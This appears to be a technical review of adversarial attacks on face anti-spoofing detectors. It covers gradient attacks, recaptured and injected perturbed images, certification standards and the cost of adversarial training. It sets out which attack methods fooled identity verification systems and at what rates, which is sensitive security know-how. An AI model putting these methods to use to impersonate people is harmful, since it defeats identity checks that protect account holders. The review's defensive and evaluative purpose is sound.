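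The tests used CelebA-Spoof, with 600,000 images for training the generators and 10,000 others for each evaluation. The main target was ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network. Without maps or perturbation, it was wrong on 0.02% of images. The maps alone, with no gradient step, changed 71.29% of its decisions. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with and without the maps and with and without the texture filter. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness, and the sparse attack changes only a few pixels.

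| Attack | No maps | Maps, no texture filter | Maps with texture filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 68.99 | 71.21 | 91.20 |
| C&W, ε = 0.1 | 72.39 | 84.03 | 91.22 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 70.45 | 88.32 | 94.71 |
| Spatial, ε = 0.06 | 47.86 | 80.01 | 94.43 |
| Sparse, ε = 0.5 | 12.61 | 67.55 | 78.32 |

For FGSM, the texture filter accounts for 20 of the 22 points gained. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that convolutional networks rely heavily on texture, which earlier work had found for ordinary photos. For PGD, the filter accounts for only 6 of the 24 points, and the maps would have helped considerably without it. So texture matters in this detector, but the table doesn't show that reliance on texture is its main weakness.

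Other ways of altering the image before computing the gradient helped less. With FGSM at ε = 0.06, combinations of flips, rotations and colour changes raised the success rate from 65.78% to 81.52% on average. The best existing method for highlighting the regions a network relies on raised it to 80.00%, and the team's own maps of those regions raised it to 90.46%.

Several details make these numbers harder to interpret. The test images included real faces as well as spoofs, so a success could be a real face that the detector rejected, and 91% is not the share of spoofs that passed. The budgets are also large, because ε = 0.1 is about 26 brightness levels, over three times the 8 levels in the linear example. The formula uses the map only to compute the gradient, but the 71.29% result is possible only if the tested images contained a map, and ε does not limit the size of that map.

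The attacks without maps were also oddly weak. Raising the FGSM budget from 0.06 to 0.2 increased its success rate only from 65.78% to 69.83%. In a linear model, the larger budget would have more than tripled the shift in the total and should have flipped the decision on many of the remaining images. The gradient at the original image was evidently a poor approximation further away. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, but it did little better than FGSM here, although it succeeded nearly every time against some published detectors. Part of the improvement from the maps may therefore come from fixing an attack that should have worked better without them.

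### Attacking one output at a time

Because all the branches share a backbone, a perturbation aimed at one output can affect the others. Yang and colleagues computed FGSM perturbations against each output of ResNet-18 in turn and counted how often the real-or-spoof decision changed:

| Output attacked | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Real-or-spoof decision | 65.78% | 90.46% |
| Illumination | 64.75% | 76.79% |
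| Spoof type | 64.55% | 75.59% |
| Facial attributes | 63.41% | 42.01% |
| Depth map | 0.41% | 66.94% |
| Reflection map | 0.01% | 66.57% |

(For facial attributes with maps, the paper prints 62.01% in one place, but its accuracy figure of 57.99% for the same test implies 42.01%.)

The maps made every attack more effective except the one on facial attributes. Yang and colleagues conclude that attribute labels are redundant for spoof detection, since whether someone wears glasses or has a beard is mostly unrelated to whether the face is real. That fits the results with maps but not those without, where attacking the attributes changed almost as many decisions as attacking the decision itself.

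According to Yang and colleagues, the boundary between real and spoof depth lies close to the boundary between "real" and "spoof" decisions, and the map helps the perturbation cross both. But the maps alone changed 71.29% of decisions, compared with 66.94% for maps and a depth attack together. If the tested images contained the map, the depth perturbation did not increase the share of changed decisions.

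Another explanation is possible if the team used the map only to compute the gradient. A well-trained network already predicts nearly the right depth map for an unperturbed image, so the error that the attacker wants to increase is close to its minimum, where the gradient is almost zero and its signs may be little better than random. Since FGSM uses only the signs, it would add something similar to random noise, which barely changes the decision. Adding a map first would push the depth output away from its target and give the gradient a clear direction. Under either explanation, the jump from 0.4% to 67% is weak evidence of how much the decision depends on depth.

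A reverse test is more informative on that point. The team attacked the real-or-spoof decision and measured how much the other outputs changed, relative to their size. In ResNet-18, the change was 13.60 for reflections and 6.60 for illumination, but only 0.10 for depth. Depth changed just as little or less in two of the three other backbones. A perturbed spoof can therefore pass as real while the network's depth map for it barely changes. The depth branch adds a training target, but the decision branch seems to make little use of what the network learns from it. Yang and colleagues consider this an important problem for detectors that have only a colour camera. The large changes in reflections and illumination suggest that the decision depends more on light cues.

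### Comparing backbones

The other backbones were VGG-13 and DenseNet-121, which are convolutional, and Swin, a vision transformer. The table shows the accuracy of the real-or-spoof decision, first on unperturbed images and then when the team attacked each output with FGSM and the maps:

| Output attacked | VGG-13 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.16% | 99.88% | 99.71% | 99.89% |
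| Real-or-spoof decision | 28.76% | 9.54% | 27.44% | 9.62% |
| Illumination | 27.36% | 23.21% | 29.99% | 29.65% |
| Spoof type | 34.62% | 24.41% | 38.38% | 16.84% |
| Depth map | 44.83% | 33.06% | 36.86% | 33.02% |
| Reflection map | 64.84% | 33.43% | 33.04% | 34.08% |
| Facial attributes | 78.49% | 57.99% | 65.98% | 46.23% |

Yang and colleagues describe VGG and DenseNet as more robust at roughly equal accuracy, but VGG misjudges 5.84% of unperturbed images, about 20 times as many as DenseNet. DenseNet supports their claim better, though it still misjudges nearly three in four attacked images. The size of the perturbations is also uncertain, because they give ε = 0.2 for this comparison but report the same 9.54% for ResNet elsewhere at ε = 0.06.

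The team then attacked each backbone with perturbations computed on the others. Their table does not show whether the rows or the columns are the attackers, but the overall range is the same either way. Across the twelve pairs of different networks, accuracy fell to between 23% and 81% without the maps and between 9% and 37% with them. Perturbations with maps transferred to every network, as would be expected if the networks had learned similar fragile features from the same dataset. Peng and colleagues found much less reliable transfer between spoof detectors, but their perturbations had to remain effective after being shown on a screen and captured by a phone camera.

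The transfer results also cast doubt on the ranking of the backbones. Without the maps, VGG and DenseNet each lost more accuracy to perturbations computed on Swin than to perturbations computed on themselves, under either reading of the table. An attacker who has a network's own gradients should do at least as well as one who borrows another network's. FGSM must therefore have missed harmful perturbations, and VGG and DenseNet may only appear robust because their gradients were less useful to a one-step attack.

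### Shortcuts in texture and frequency

A shortcut is a pattern that separates the classes in the training data but does not reliably indicate a spoof. Detectors seem to learn many of them. In tests by Lorenz and colleagues, DeepPixBiS, a detector trained with pixel-wise supervision, made no errors on Replay-Attack after training on that dataset. On three other datasets, its average error rate was between 47.4% and 61.3%, about as bad as guessing. It had learned patterns specific to the cameras, screens and rooms of Replay-Attack.

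Researchers have recently looked for shortcuts by splitting images into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the image, such as shading, and high frequencies describe fine detail, such as skin grain or printer dots. In *Towards Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing from a Frequency Shortcut View*, Cao and Ma (2025) measured how strongly the training loss depended on each frequency band during the first 8,000 steps. For SSDG, an earlier detector designed to work across datasets, the loss depended most strongly on the same few bands throughout.

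Cao and Ma identify the bands of the spectrum that the network is probably using as shortcuts and suppress them during training, so that it has to learn from the rest. The resulting detector used almost the whole spectrum. When they trained it on three datasets and tested it on a fourth, its error rate averaged 7.40% over the four possible combinations. They nevertheless state that it remains vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Using more bands protects a detector when one of them becomes uninformative on a new camera, but an attacker with access to the detector's gradient can perturb all of them at once.

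It is also unclear which frequencies make networks vulnerable. Most of the evidence that high frequencies are responsible comes from a related task, detecting AI-generated faces. In *Frequency Bias Matters*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained four types of network to tell real faces from generated ones, then repeated the training and testing with the high frequencies removed. Accuracy fell on the kind of fake seen in training. Robustness to compression, noise and FGSM, and accuracy on fakes from another generator, rose significantly for two of the four networks. In a second experiment, a small network's robustness improved for about six rounds of training and then declined, which Liu and colleagues attribute to networks learning high frequencies late. They consider the hypothesis confirmed, but the support is weaker than that because the first experiment showed a clear improvement in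 only two of the four networks.

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found nearly the opposite. They studied six tasks in which fine texture should matter most, including classifying tissue samples and fabrics and detecting AI-generated images. The networks based most of their decisions on a few low frequencies, even though higher ones were better predictors. Removing the lowest frequencies from the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on familiar data and up to 40% on altered images, such as ones with artificial fog. None of the six tasks was spoof detection, but something similar may happen there. In *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025), Zheng and colleagues describe a spoof detector that hides low frequencies at random during training because they carry details specific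 to each dataset.

Both sets of results can be right, since a network may use whichever band most easily separates its training images, which depends on the data. But the results are evidence against any defence that filters out the same band for every detector.

Some new detectors use texture and frequency more explicitly. *FA3-CLIP* (2025) adds a separate frequency stream to a CLIP-based detector to pick up cues that are hard to find in the pixels. *From Intuition to Investigation* (2026) describes a multimodal language model that can call tools while it examines a face, including a local-binary-pattern tool for skin texture and a Fourier tool for moiré. In one example, the Fourier tool finds no strong evidence, but the model still classifies the face as a spoof based on the shape of a mask and the texture result.

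These tools make a verdict easier for a person to check, but the measurements are still sensitive to small changes. On smooth skin, neighbouring pixels may differ by one or two brightness levels, so a perturbation of a few levels can reverse many of the brighter-or-darker comparisons that make up a local binary pattern.

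## Does the attack survive a camera, and what if the camera is bypassed?

Showing a perturbed image to a camera weakens most attacks but does not reliably stop them. In the main experiment on this question, perturbations designed to survive recapture got past a complete face authentication system about 80% of the time. An attacker can also avoid the camera by feeding images directly into the system's data path. Testing programmes have begun to cover this route, but none appears to require tests with calculated perturbations.

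### Why the camera is a special problem here

An attacker who goes through the camera has to print or display the perturbed image and let the camera capture it again, a process called rebroadcast. Rebroadcast can destroy a faint perturbation, but some perturbations have survived it in other tasks. Researchers have fooled a face matcher with printed eyeglass frames and a road-sign classifier with altered stop signs.

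*Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain* (Zhang, Tondi and Barni, 2019) describes a further difficulty specific to spoof detection. Photographing a picture of a live face from a screen changes its correct label from live to spoof, whereas a picture of a stop sign would keep its label. The detector also looks for the traces that the screen leaves.

The attacker's original photo of the victim contains no such traces, so the detector would probably accept it as a file. Displaying the photo to a camera adds the traces, and the perturbation has to hide them. But the attacker has to display the perturbed image too, which adds the traces again, so the perturbation must compensate for traces that are not yet in the image when the attacker computes it.

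A linear model shows how much this can weaken an attack. Suppose a displayed photo has a total of −2, which corresponds to a 0.12 probability of being real, and a perturbation adds 3. As a file, the perturbed image has a total of 1 and a probability of 0.73, so it passes at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose that displaying and photographing the image a second time removes half of the perturbation's effect and adds new traces worth −1. The total becomes −2 + 1.5 − 1 = −1.5, the probability falls to 0.18, and the detector rejects the image. To pass, the perturbation would have to add more than 6, over twice the 3 it adds here.

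### Five digital attacks, before and after recapture

Zhang and colleagues attacked a system with three stages. One network found the face, another matched it to an enrolled person, and the spoof detector then classified the cropped face as real or spoofed. For the detector, the team took a VGG-16 network pretrained on general images and fine-tuned it on about 13,000 frames from the real-face videos in Replay-Mobile and about 30,000 phone photos of a screen playing such videos. The detector classified 93.17% of the test images correctly.

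The team then prepared 160 spoof images of nine people. The detector rejected all of them when the team displayed them without a perturbation, so ordinary errors cannot explain the later successes. The team perturbed these images with five standard white-box attacks, each at two strengths. The typical change per pixel was about 22 brightness levels out of 255 for the stronger version and about 13 for the weaker one. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

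| Attack | Stronger, as a file | Stronger, recaptured | Weaker, as a file | Weaker, recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.00 | 26.99 | 87.29 | 8.77 |
| Basic iterative method (repeated FGSM) | 100.0 | 42.24 | 100.0 | 28.48 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 100.0 | 32.50 | 100.0 | 13.75 |
| Gradient (one step) | 77.20 | 35.99 | 86.32 | 18.88 |
| Iterative gradient | 100.0 | 39.53 | 100.0 | 27.38 |

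Every attack lost more than half of its success rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard digital attacks fail when used unchanged in the physical world. This understates the risk from the strongest attack, which still succeeded 42.24% of the time. At that rate, an intruder who made three independent attempts would get in about four times out of five.

The camera may not account for the whole drop, because a recaptured image had to pass face detection and matching as well as fool the spoof detector, while a file only had to fool the spoof detector. Several of the rates for recaptured images do not correspond to a whole number of images out of 160, which suggests that the number of tests varied between attacks.

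Recapture may weaken an attack much less on other equipment. In Peng and colleagues' test, about three in four recaptured PGD images still fooled the detector that the attacker knew. How much the attack weakens evidently depends on the detector, the screen, the camera and the details of the attack.

### Averaging over distortions

A standard attack looks for a perturbation that works on one exact image. Zhang and colleagues looked for one that works on average over many distorted versions of the image, a method called expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues had introduced for 3D-printed objects. In the notation used so far, the attacker looks for

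$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim R}\big[L(\theta,\, r(x+\delta),\, \text{real})\big] + \lambda \|\delta\|$$

where $x$ is the spoof image, $r$ is a distortion drawn at random from a set $R$, and $L$ is the loss measured against the label "real", so it is low when the detector accepts the image. The last term penalises large changes, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily.

For example, suppose one perturbation gives a loss of 0.05 on the undistorted image, 3.0 when the image is tilted and 2.5 when it is dimmed, an average of 1.85. A second perturbation gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, an average of 0.5. A standard attack would select the first, which works almost perfectly on the exact file but fails under either distortion. An attack that minimises the average loss would select the second, which passes in all three cases at a decision threshold of 0.5.

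With no penalty on the size of the change, 82.5% of the recaptured images passed all three stages of the system. With a penalty, the distortion was smaller and 75% passed. The best standard attacks of similar strength had reached 42.24% and 28.48%. When given directly to the spoof detector as files, all 320 images fooled it.

The spoof detector also produced nearly all the rejections. Only two of the 28 failures without the penalty, and two of the 40 with it, occurred because the matcher identified the face as someone else's. The face-finding stage rejected none. A perturbation aimed at one network barely affected the other two, even though it was large enough for a person to notice.

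In some images, the perturbed face was slightly misaligned with the rest of the picture. A more refined detector might pick this up, so the team corrected 100 images by hand and retested them. The attack still succeeded on 80% of them, so it did not depend on the misalignment, and a defence should not rely on detecting it.

It is less clear why averaging worked so well. The simulated distortions changed geometry, colour, brightness and sharpness, but did not include moiré, one of the best-known traces of a screen. A perturbation that survives many distortions may push the score so far past the threshold that added moiré does not bring it back. Alternatively, this detector may have relied mostly on colour and sharpness, which the simulation did cover. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for defence because, if the second is correct, a detector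 that relied on moiré might be harder to fool in this way.

### Repeated attempts

Most authentication systems allow several tries before they block a user. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculated the chance of getting in at least once in three tries. Suppose an attacker has $N_t$ perturbed images of a victim, of which $N_f$ would fail, and picks three different ones at random. The attacker stays out only if all three are failures, so the chance of success is

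$$1 - \frac{\binom{N_f}{3}}{\binom{N_t}{3}}$$

where $\binom{n}{3}$ is the number of ways to choose three items from $n$. For the person who was hardest to impersonate, 12 of 20 images failed. There are 220 ways to choose three of the 12 failures and 1,140 ways to choose three of the 20 images, so the chance of success is 1 − 220/1,140, or 80.7%. A single try would have succeeded only 40% of the time.

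Averaged over the nine people, the three-try success rate was 97.04% for images made without the penalty and 95.82% for images made with it. Without the penalty, the rate was exactly 100% for seven of the nine people, because at most two of each person's images had failed, so any three different images included at least one success. This 100% rate depends on the small number of images and on treating each image's result as fixed. In practice, the same image might pass on one showing and fail on the next.

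More attempts further increase the attacker's chance of success. The revision history of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an industry group's certification rules for sign-in technology, shows that a 2017 draft introduced a limit of five attempts. With five tries, the success rate against the hardest person would be 94.9%. The least effective attack in the table, at 8.77% per try, would succeed about 37% of the time in five independent tries.

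A limit on attempts is still worth having because it blocks attacks that search by trial and error, such as pixel attacks. It does little against an attacker who already has working images, because the first few tries are enough. To keep the attacker's overall chance of success below 1% over five independent tries, a detector would have to accept fewer than about one perturbed spoof in 500. Operators therefore need either a low attack success rate per attempt as well as a limit, or a different kind of check, such as a passcode, after the first failure.

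### How far the experiment carries over

These figures come from tests of one detector in one laboratory. The team collected the spoof images for training in the same room where they later ran the attacks. They used a single monitor and still images, and left printed attacks and video for future work. The attack was white-box, and the team also had a duplicate of the phone that served as the system's camera. An attacker who lacked access to the model, or who did not know which camera the system used, would probably do worse.

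The training data may have made the attack harder. The real faces came straight from the Replay-Mobile videos, while the laboratory's phone took all the spoof images. The detector could therefore have learned to treat any image from that phone as a spoof, and the perturbation would have had to overcome this too. Such a detector could also reject too many live people to be usable, and the experiment does not show how often the system would have accepted a live person in front of the phone.

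Other physical attacks don't display the whole face on a screen. Chen and colleagues, for example, put printed glasses on a mask. This experiment doesn't show how well such attacks work, because they use different materials and leave different traces.

### Bypassing the camera

Injection attacks, which replace the camera's image, pose the greatest risk in remote identity verification, such as when someone opens a bank account from home. According to ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international standard, this is because the user owns and controls the camera, while the service usually checks the images on its own server. The service has no sure way to tell whether the images came from a real camera.

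According to *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), injection appeals to attackers because the image loses little or no quality and there is no screen in view, which the best spoof detectors would now recognise easily. Carta directs a test laboratory and edits both the European specification on injection attacks and its planned international successor.

Both advantages also apply to perturbed images. Without recapture, the digital success rates apply again, including the 100% for all the iterative attacks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Those rates are for an attacker who knows the model and whose pixel values arrive intact. A service that compresses or resizes images before analysing them could weaken a perturbation, though probably less than a screen and a camera would.

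Injection is also easier to repeat. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics regard presentation attacks as manual and small in scale, according to *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, a July 2026 article in the trade publication Biometric Update. Someone has to hold up each print or wear each mask, whereas an attacker who has found a way to inject images can reuse it many times.

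Reliable figures on how often this happens are scarce. Carta cites a 783% increase in injection attacks in 2024, but the figure comes from iProov, which sells protection against them, and a percentage increase means little without the starting number.

### Would an attacker with digital access need a perturbation?

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2019 that an attacker who could feed images into the system would not need adversarial examples. The attacker could send an ordinary photo of the victim, which contains no traces of rebroadcast, and the spoof detector would accept it as real. The argument is sound for a system that checks a single still image and looks only for those traces.

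Many systems now check more than that. ISO/IEC's draft distinguishes defences that protect the data path, such as authenticating the capture device, from defences that examine the images themselves. It recommends using both. The checks on images fall into two types:

- In a challenge-response check, the system asks for something that a prepared image is unlikely to contain. It may ask the user to turn their head, or it may change the camera's focus and look for the effect in the video. Choosing among many possible sequences at random makes it harder to prepare a video in advance, and ISO/IEC gives more than a hundred possible orders as an example of a large enough number.
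- Artefact detection looks for signs of manipulation, such as unusual blur around the eyes or mouth or an unexpected image resolution.

An ordinary photo cannot show a head turning on request, so the attacker may need a manipulated or generated video, which may contain artefacts. A perturbation cannot produce the requested movement, but it might make a network that detects artefacts classify a manipulated face as real. Yu, Li and colleagues' white-box attack similarly made a fine-tuned language model less accurate on deepfakes.

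The 2019 argument therefore no longer covers every system, although the reply to it is partly an inference. The test of the language model used individual images, with no challenge and no face matcher. Someone attacking a complete service would have to perturb a whole video, keep the victim recognisable and respond correctly to the challenge. A defender might also add a test for perturbed inputs. None of the experiments described so far measured how often an attack would pass all these checks.

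### What the standards ask laboratories to test

The standards are divided by how the attack reaches the system. ISO/IEC 30107 covers only attacks presented to the camera, which include printed and displayed perturbations but not injected ones. Part 3, on testing, leaves much to the laboratory. Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* points out that ISO/IEC 30107 defines no levels of attack and no pass mark, and that the test laboratory iBeta sets its own. Paravision sells spoof detectors, but this point concerns the standard, not its products. A certificate under that standard is therefore evidence about perturbations only if the laboratory chose to test them.

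The FIDO Alliance's January 2025 rules cover face matching and presentation-attack detection. The Alliance added deepfake videos to its presentation attacks in 2023 and, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved*, has since added requirements on injection attacks. A deepfake does not have to be tuned to a particular detector, so testing with deepfakes cannot replace testing with calculated perturbations.

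Europe has had a separate specification for injection attacks since 2024. CEN, the European standards committee, approved its *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) for provisional use over an initial three years. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), covers planning tests of injection-attack detection and excludes tests with presentation attacks. A laboratory that follows only this specification would therefore never show a perturbed print to the camera.

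The international successor will be ISO/IEC 25456. ISO's website still lists ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* as a working draft, and *Fraud evolved* quotes an estimate of almost two more years before it becomes a mature standard. The first draft, from April 2025, builds on the European specification and sets these minimum requirements:

| Level | Kinds of injected image | Methods of injection | Working time |
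|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None; a declaration of conformity | None | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a test centre |
| Substantial | 10 | 2 | 25 person-days |
| High | 15 | 3 | 30 person-days |

The draft's examples of injected images include replays, edited and morphed images, deepfakes and synthetic faces, but not calculated perturbations. However, the laboratory chooses the attacks, and at the two higher levels it must include some that the product's own threat description does not list. Under the draft, evaluators should also consider that an image may work only against one system, after an analysis of how that system detects attacks. A perturbation computed from a detector's gradients fits this case well.

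If a laboratory tried an adversarial attack and it worked, the result would probably count. An attack has to succeed at least twice. The laboratory adds up points for the effort the attack took, including time, expertise, inside knowledge and access to the product. The product fails if the total puts the attack at or below the level of the evaluation.

Suppose several experts needed up to 25 days, closely guarded information about the model, and a test version with no limit on tries to develop a perturbation. With ISO/IEC's weights, development would score 6 for time, 7 for expertise, 6 for knowledge and 2 for access, or 21. If a proficient attacker could then repeat the attack within a day after some adjustment to the real system, that would add 3 for time, 2 for expertise and 2 for access, for a total of 28. To pass even at the Substantial level despite a successful attack, a product needs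 the attack to score at least 40, which counts as "high", or the laboratory to judge it impractical. This product would therefore fail unless the laboratory judged the attack impractical.

### Laboratory results and the US government's tests

iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* describes an evaluation of the company's product at the High level of CEN/TS 18099. Over 40 days of independent testing, the product blocked every injection attempt and wrongly rejected 1.3% of real users. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but 40 days is a substantial effort, and the low rejection rate shows that the product did not succeed by rejecting everyone. What it implies for calculated perturbations depends on whether the laboratory tried any, and with how much knowledge of the model.

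The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests products side by side in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes the results for 18 spoof detectors, which became public in March 2026. Six were active systems, which ask the user to do something, and 12 were passive. Three active systems met at least the minimum standard for rejecting spoofs, but only one passive system did. That system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of spoofs and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users.

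One active system accepted no spoofs but rejected about 6% of real users, slightly more than the 5% limit. It is probably the product of Identy.io, which states in *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) that it was the only one of the 18 vendors with zero attack acceptance. This result covers only the testers' spoofs, so it can't be used to estimate how many spoofs optimised against the product would get through.

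The design of the tests makes it unlikely that they included such spoofs. Facephi, another vendor, describes three classes of attack in a DHS evaluation of its product: prints and images on screens, paper masks and video replays, and sophisticated attacks that need specialised hardware and a large investment. A calculated perturbation could fit the first class because it can be printed or shown on a screen, and the third because it takes expertise to make, but Facephi's description does not mention one. Identy.io also explains that the test of passive systems used samples collected beforehand. If all 12 systems received the same samples, the testers cannot have tuned the samples to each detector.

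DHS is expanding the programme's tests to explicitly target deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents, according to *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, September 2026). These threats are more common than calculated perturbations, so it makes sense for a government programme to start with them.

A buyer can ask for a test with perturbations before a standard requires one. Under the ISO/IEC draft, each evaluation at the higher levels starts from a security target, a document that lists the threats the product should resist. The laboratory has to check that the list covers all existing threats. Researchers have published perturbation attacks on spoof detectors since at least 2019, so there is a good case for including them. Once they are listed, the laboratory has to test the product against them, and the developer can give the laboratory access to the model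 so that the test covers the white-box case.

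## What does adversarial training cost a spoof detector?

Adversarial training multiplies the computation needed to train a network and usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary images. In general image classification, this accuracy falls by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The published losses for spoof detectors are often far larger, but many probably come from training that went wrong, so the true loss is still unknown. Defences that need less computation, such as filtering the input or varying the training images, have given little protection.

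### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search for a harmful perturbation inside the training of the network:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that even the attacked images have a low loss. Neither problem has an exact solution for a deep network, so training alternates between them:

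1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Run PGD for $k$ steps against the current network to get a perturbed version of each image.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Update the parameters to lower that loss, then start again with the next batch.

An ordinary training step takes one forward pass, which computes the scores, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each attack step adds another pair of passes, so a training step with $k$ attack steps takes $k+1$ pairs. With ten attack steps, a detector that normally trains in 8 hours would need about 88 hours.

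Adversarial training adds computation only during training. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *StyleAT* that an adversarially trained model takes no longer to run than an ordinary one. They trained face matchers to resist semantic attacks, which make small but meaningful edits such as a slight change of age or pose, and cut the number of attack steps until training took no more than a few days on their hardware. Training against these weaker attacks still raised accuracy under the full-strength attacks by up to 28.6%.

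Another idea is to do adversarial training only once, while pretraining a foundation model, so that every later task inherits the robustness. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that this can work for a simplified transformer and simple artificial data. Even in this setting, the robust model needs more examples of each new task than an ordinary model.

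### PGD-AT, TRADES and AWP

The basic method, PGD-AT, trains on the perturbed images as described above. TRADES separates accuracy from stability. It minimises

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where the first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) to measure how far a perturbation can move the network's output, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. Suppose a spoof scores 0.1 without a perturbation and 0.4 with one. PGD-AT counts only the loss at 0.4, which is 0.51. TRADES counts a clean loss of 0.11 plus $\beta$ times 0.23, so a developer can choose a small $\beta$ to protect clean accuracy or a large one to protect robustness.

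This lets the developer choose between the two goals, but it doesn't remove the conflict. When *FrameShield* (2025), a system for detecting abnormal events in video, switched from standard adversarial training to TRADES, clean accuracy improved slightly and robustness dropped noticeably on every dataset.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds an attack on the network's own parameters:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{v \in V}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta+v, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

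Here $v$ is a small change to the parameters, chosen from a permitted set $V$ to increase the loss. A network whose loss stays low under such changes tends to keep more of its robustness on new images. AWP usually adds about one more forward and backward pass to each training step.

### Why clean accuracy falls

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews two related explanations for the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues showed that the conflict is inherent for some kinds of data. Ilyas and colleagues attributed it to useful but non-robust features, which adversarial training teaches a network to ignore.

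Suppose a detector measures skin texture at 100 places. Each measurement averages +0.3 for a real face and −0.3 for a spoof, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement has the right sign only 62% of the time. The sum of all 100 measurements has a mean of +30 or −30 and a standard deviation of 10, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can raise each measurement by 0.6, the mean sum for a spoof rises from −30 to +30, and 99.9% of perturbed spoofs pass as real.

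Suppose the image also contains a cue that no small perturbation can change, such as a visible paper edge, and that this cue is right 85% of the time. A detector that uses only this cue is 85% accurate with or without an attack. Adversarial training favours that detector, so clean accuracy falls by about 15 points while adversarial accuracy rises from almost nothing to 85%.

More training data would not help in this example, because the texture measurements would be just as easy to shift. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* likewise finds that adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data. But in practice, some of the loss comes from having too little data. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* cites work that improved the trade-off with extra unlabelled images.

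### How large is the loss in other vision tasks?

Papers on robust models rarely say how accurate the same network would be with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made that comparison for 184 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard:

| Benchmark and budget | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ of 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
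| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |

About half of the comparisons use a closely related network because no figure exists for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

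Pretrained models have a similar problem. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies networks that identify where a photo was taken by finding its best match among stored images. After three rounds of plain adversarial training, the share of clean photos matched correctly fell by 9.5 points for one network and 6.9 for another. With a modified method, ARAFT, it fell by 2.2 and 1.4 points over the same period. The best ARAFT versions that lost less than 5 points of clean accuracy matched 47.3% and 55.3% of attacked photos correctly. Plain adversarial training eventually matched more attacked photos, but only after losing 13 to 14 points of clean accuracy.

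The mix of training images also affects clean accuracy. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains on a mix of clean images and images with perturbations of various sizes. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 was 92.08% accurate on clean images and 43.45% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was about one point below the 93.02% that Bunzel uses for an ordinary ResNet-18, although the two training recipes may differ in other ways. Doubling the weight on clean images raised clean accuracy to 92.77%.

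Shapira and colleagues also kept clean images in the training data. Their training loss for face matchers has separate terms for clean images, semantic edits and small pixel perturbations, with adjustable weights.

### The reported losses for spoof detectors

Chen and colleagues trained several spoof detectors with PGD-AT and AWP as baselines for AdvFAS, their own defence. This selection shows accuracy after ordinary training and after adversarial training:

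| Detector and dataset | Method and budget | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepthNet, WMCA | PGD-AT, 16/255 | 91.10% → 25.43% | 22.15% → 99.87% |
| ResNet-50, WMCA | PGD-AT, 8/255 | 89.90% → 20.99% | 20.33% → 99.94% |
| ResNet-18, WMCA | AWP, 8/255 | 87.58% → 79.27% | 5.59% → 97.26% |
| CMFL, WMCA | PGD-AT, 8/255 | 86.57% → 79.27% | 2.11% → 100.0% |
| FAS-wrapper, WMCA | PGD-AT, 8/255 | 92.31% → 73.83% | 2.36% → 99.04% |
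| DepthNet, 3DMask | PGD-AT, 8/255 | 99.59% → 68.45% | 31.30% → 100.0% |

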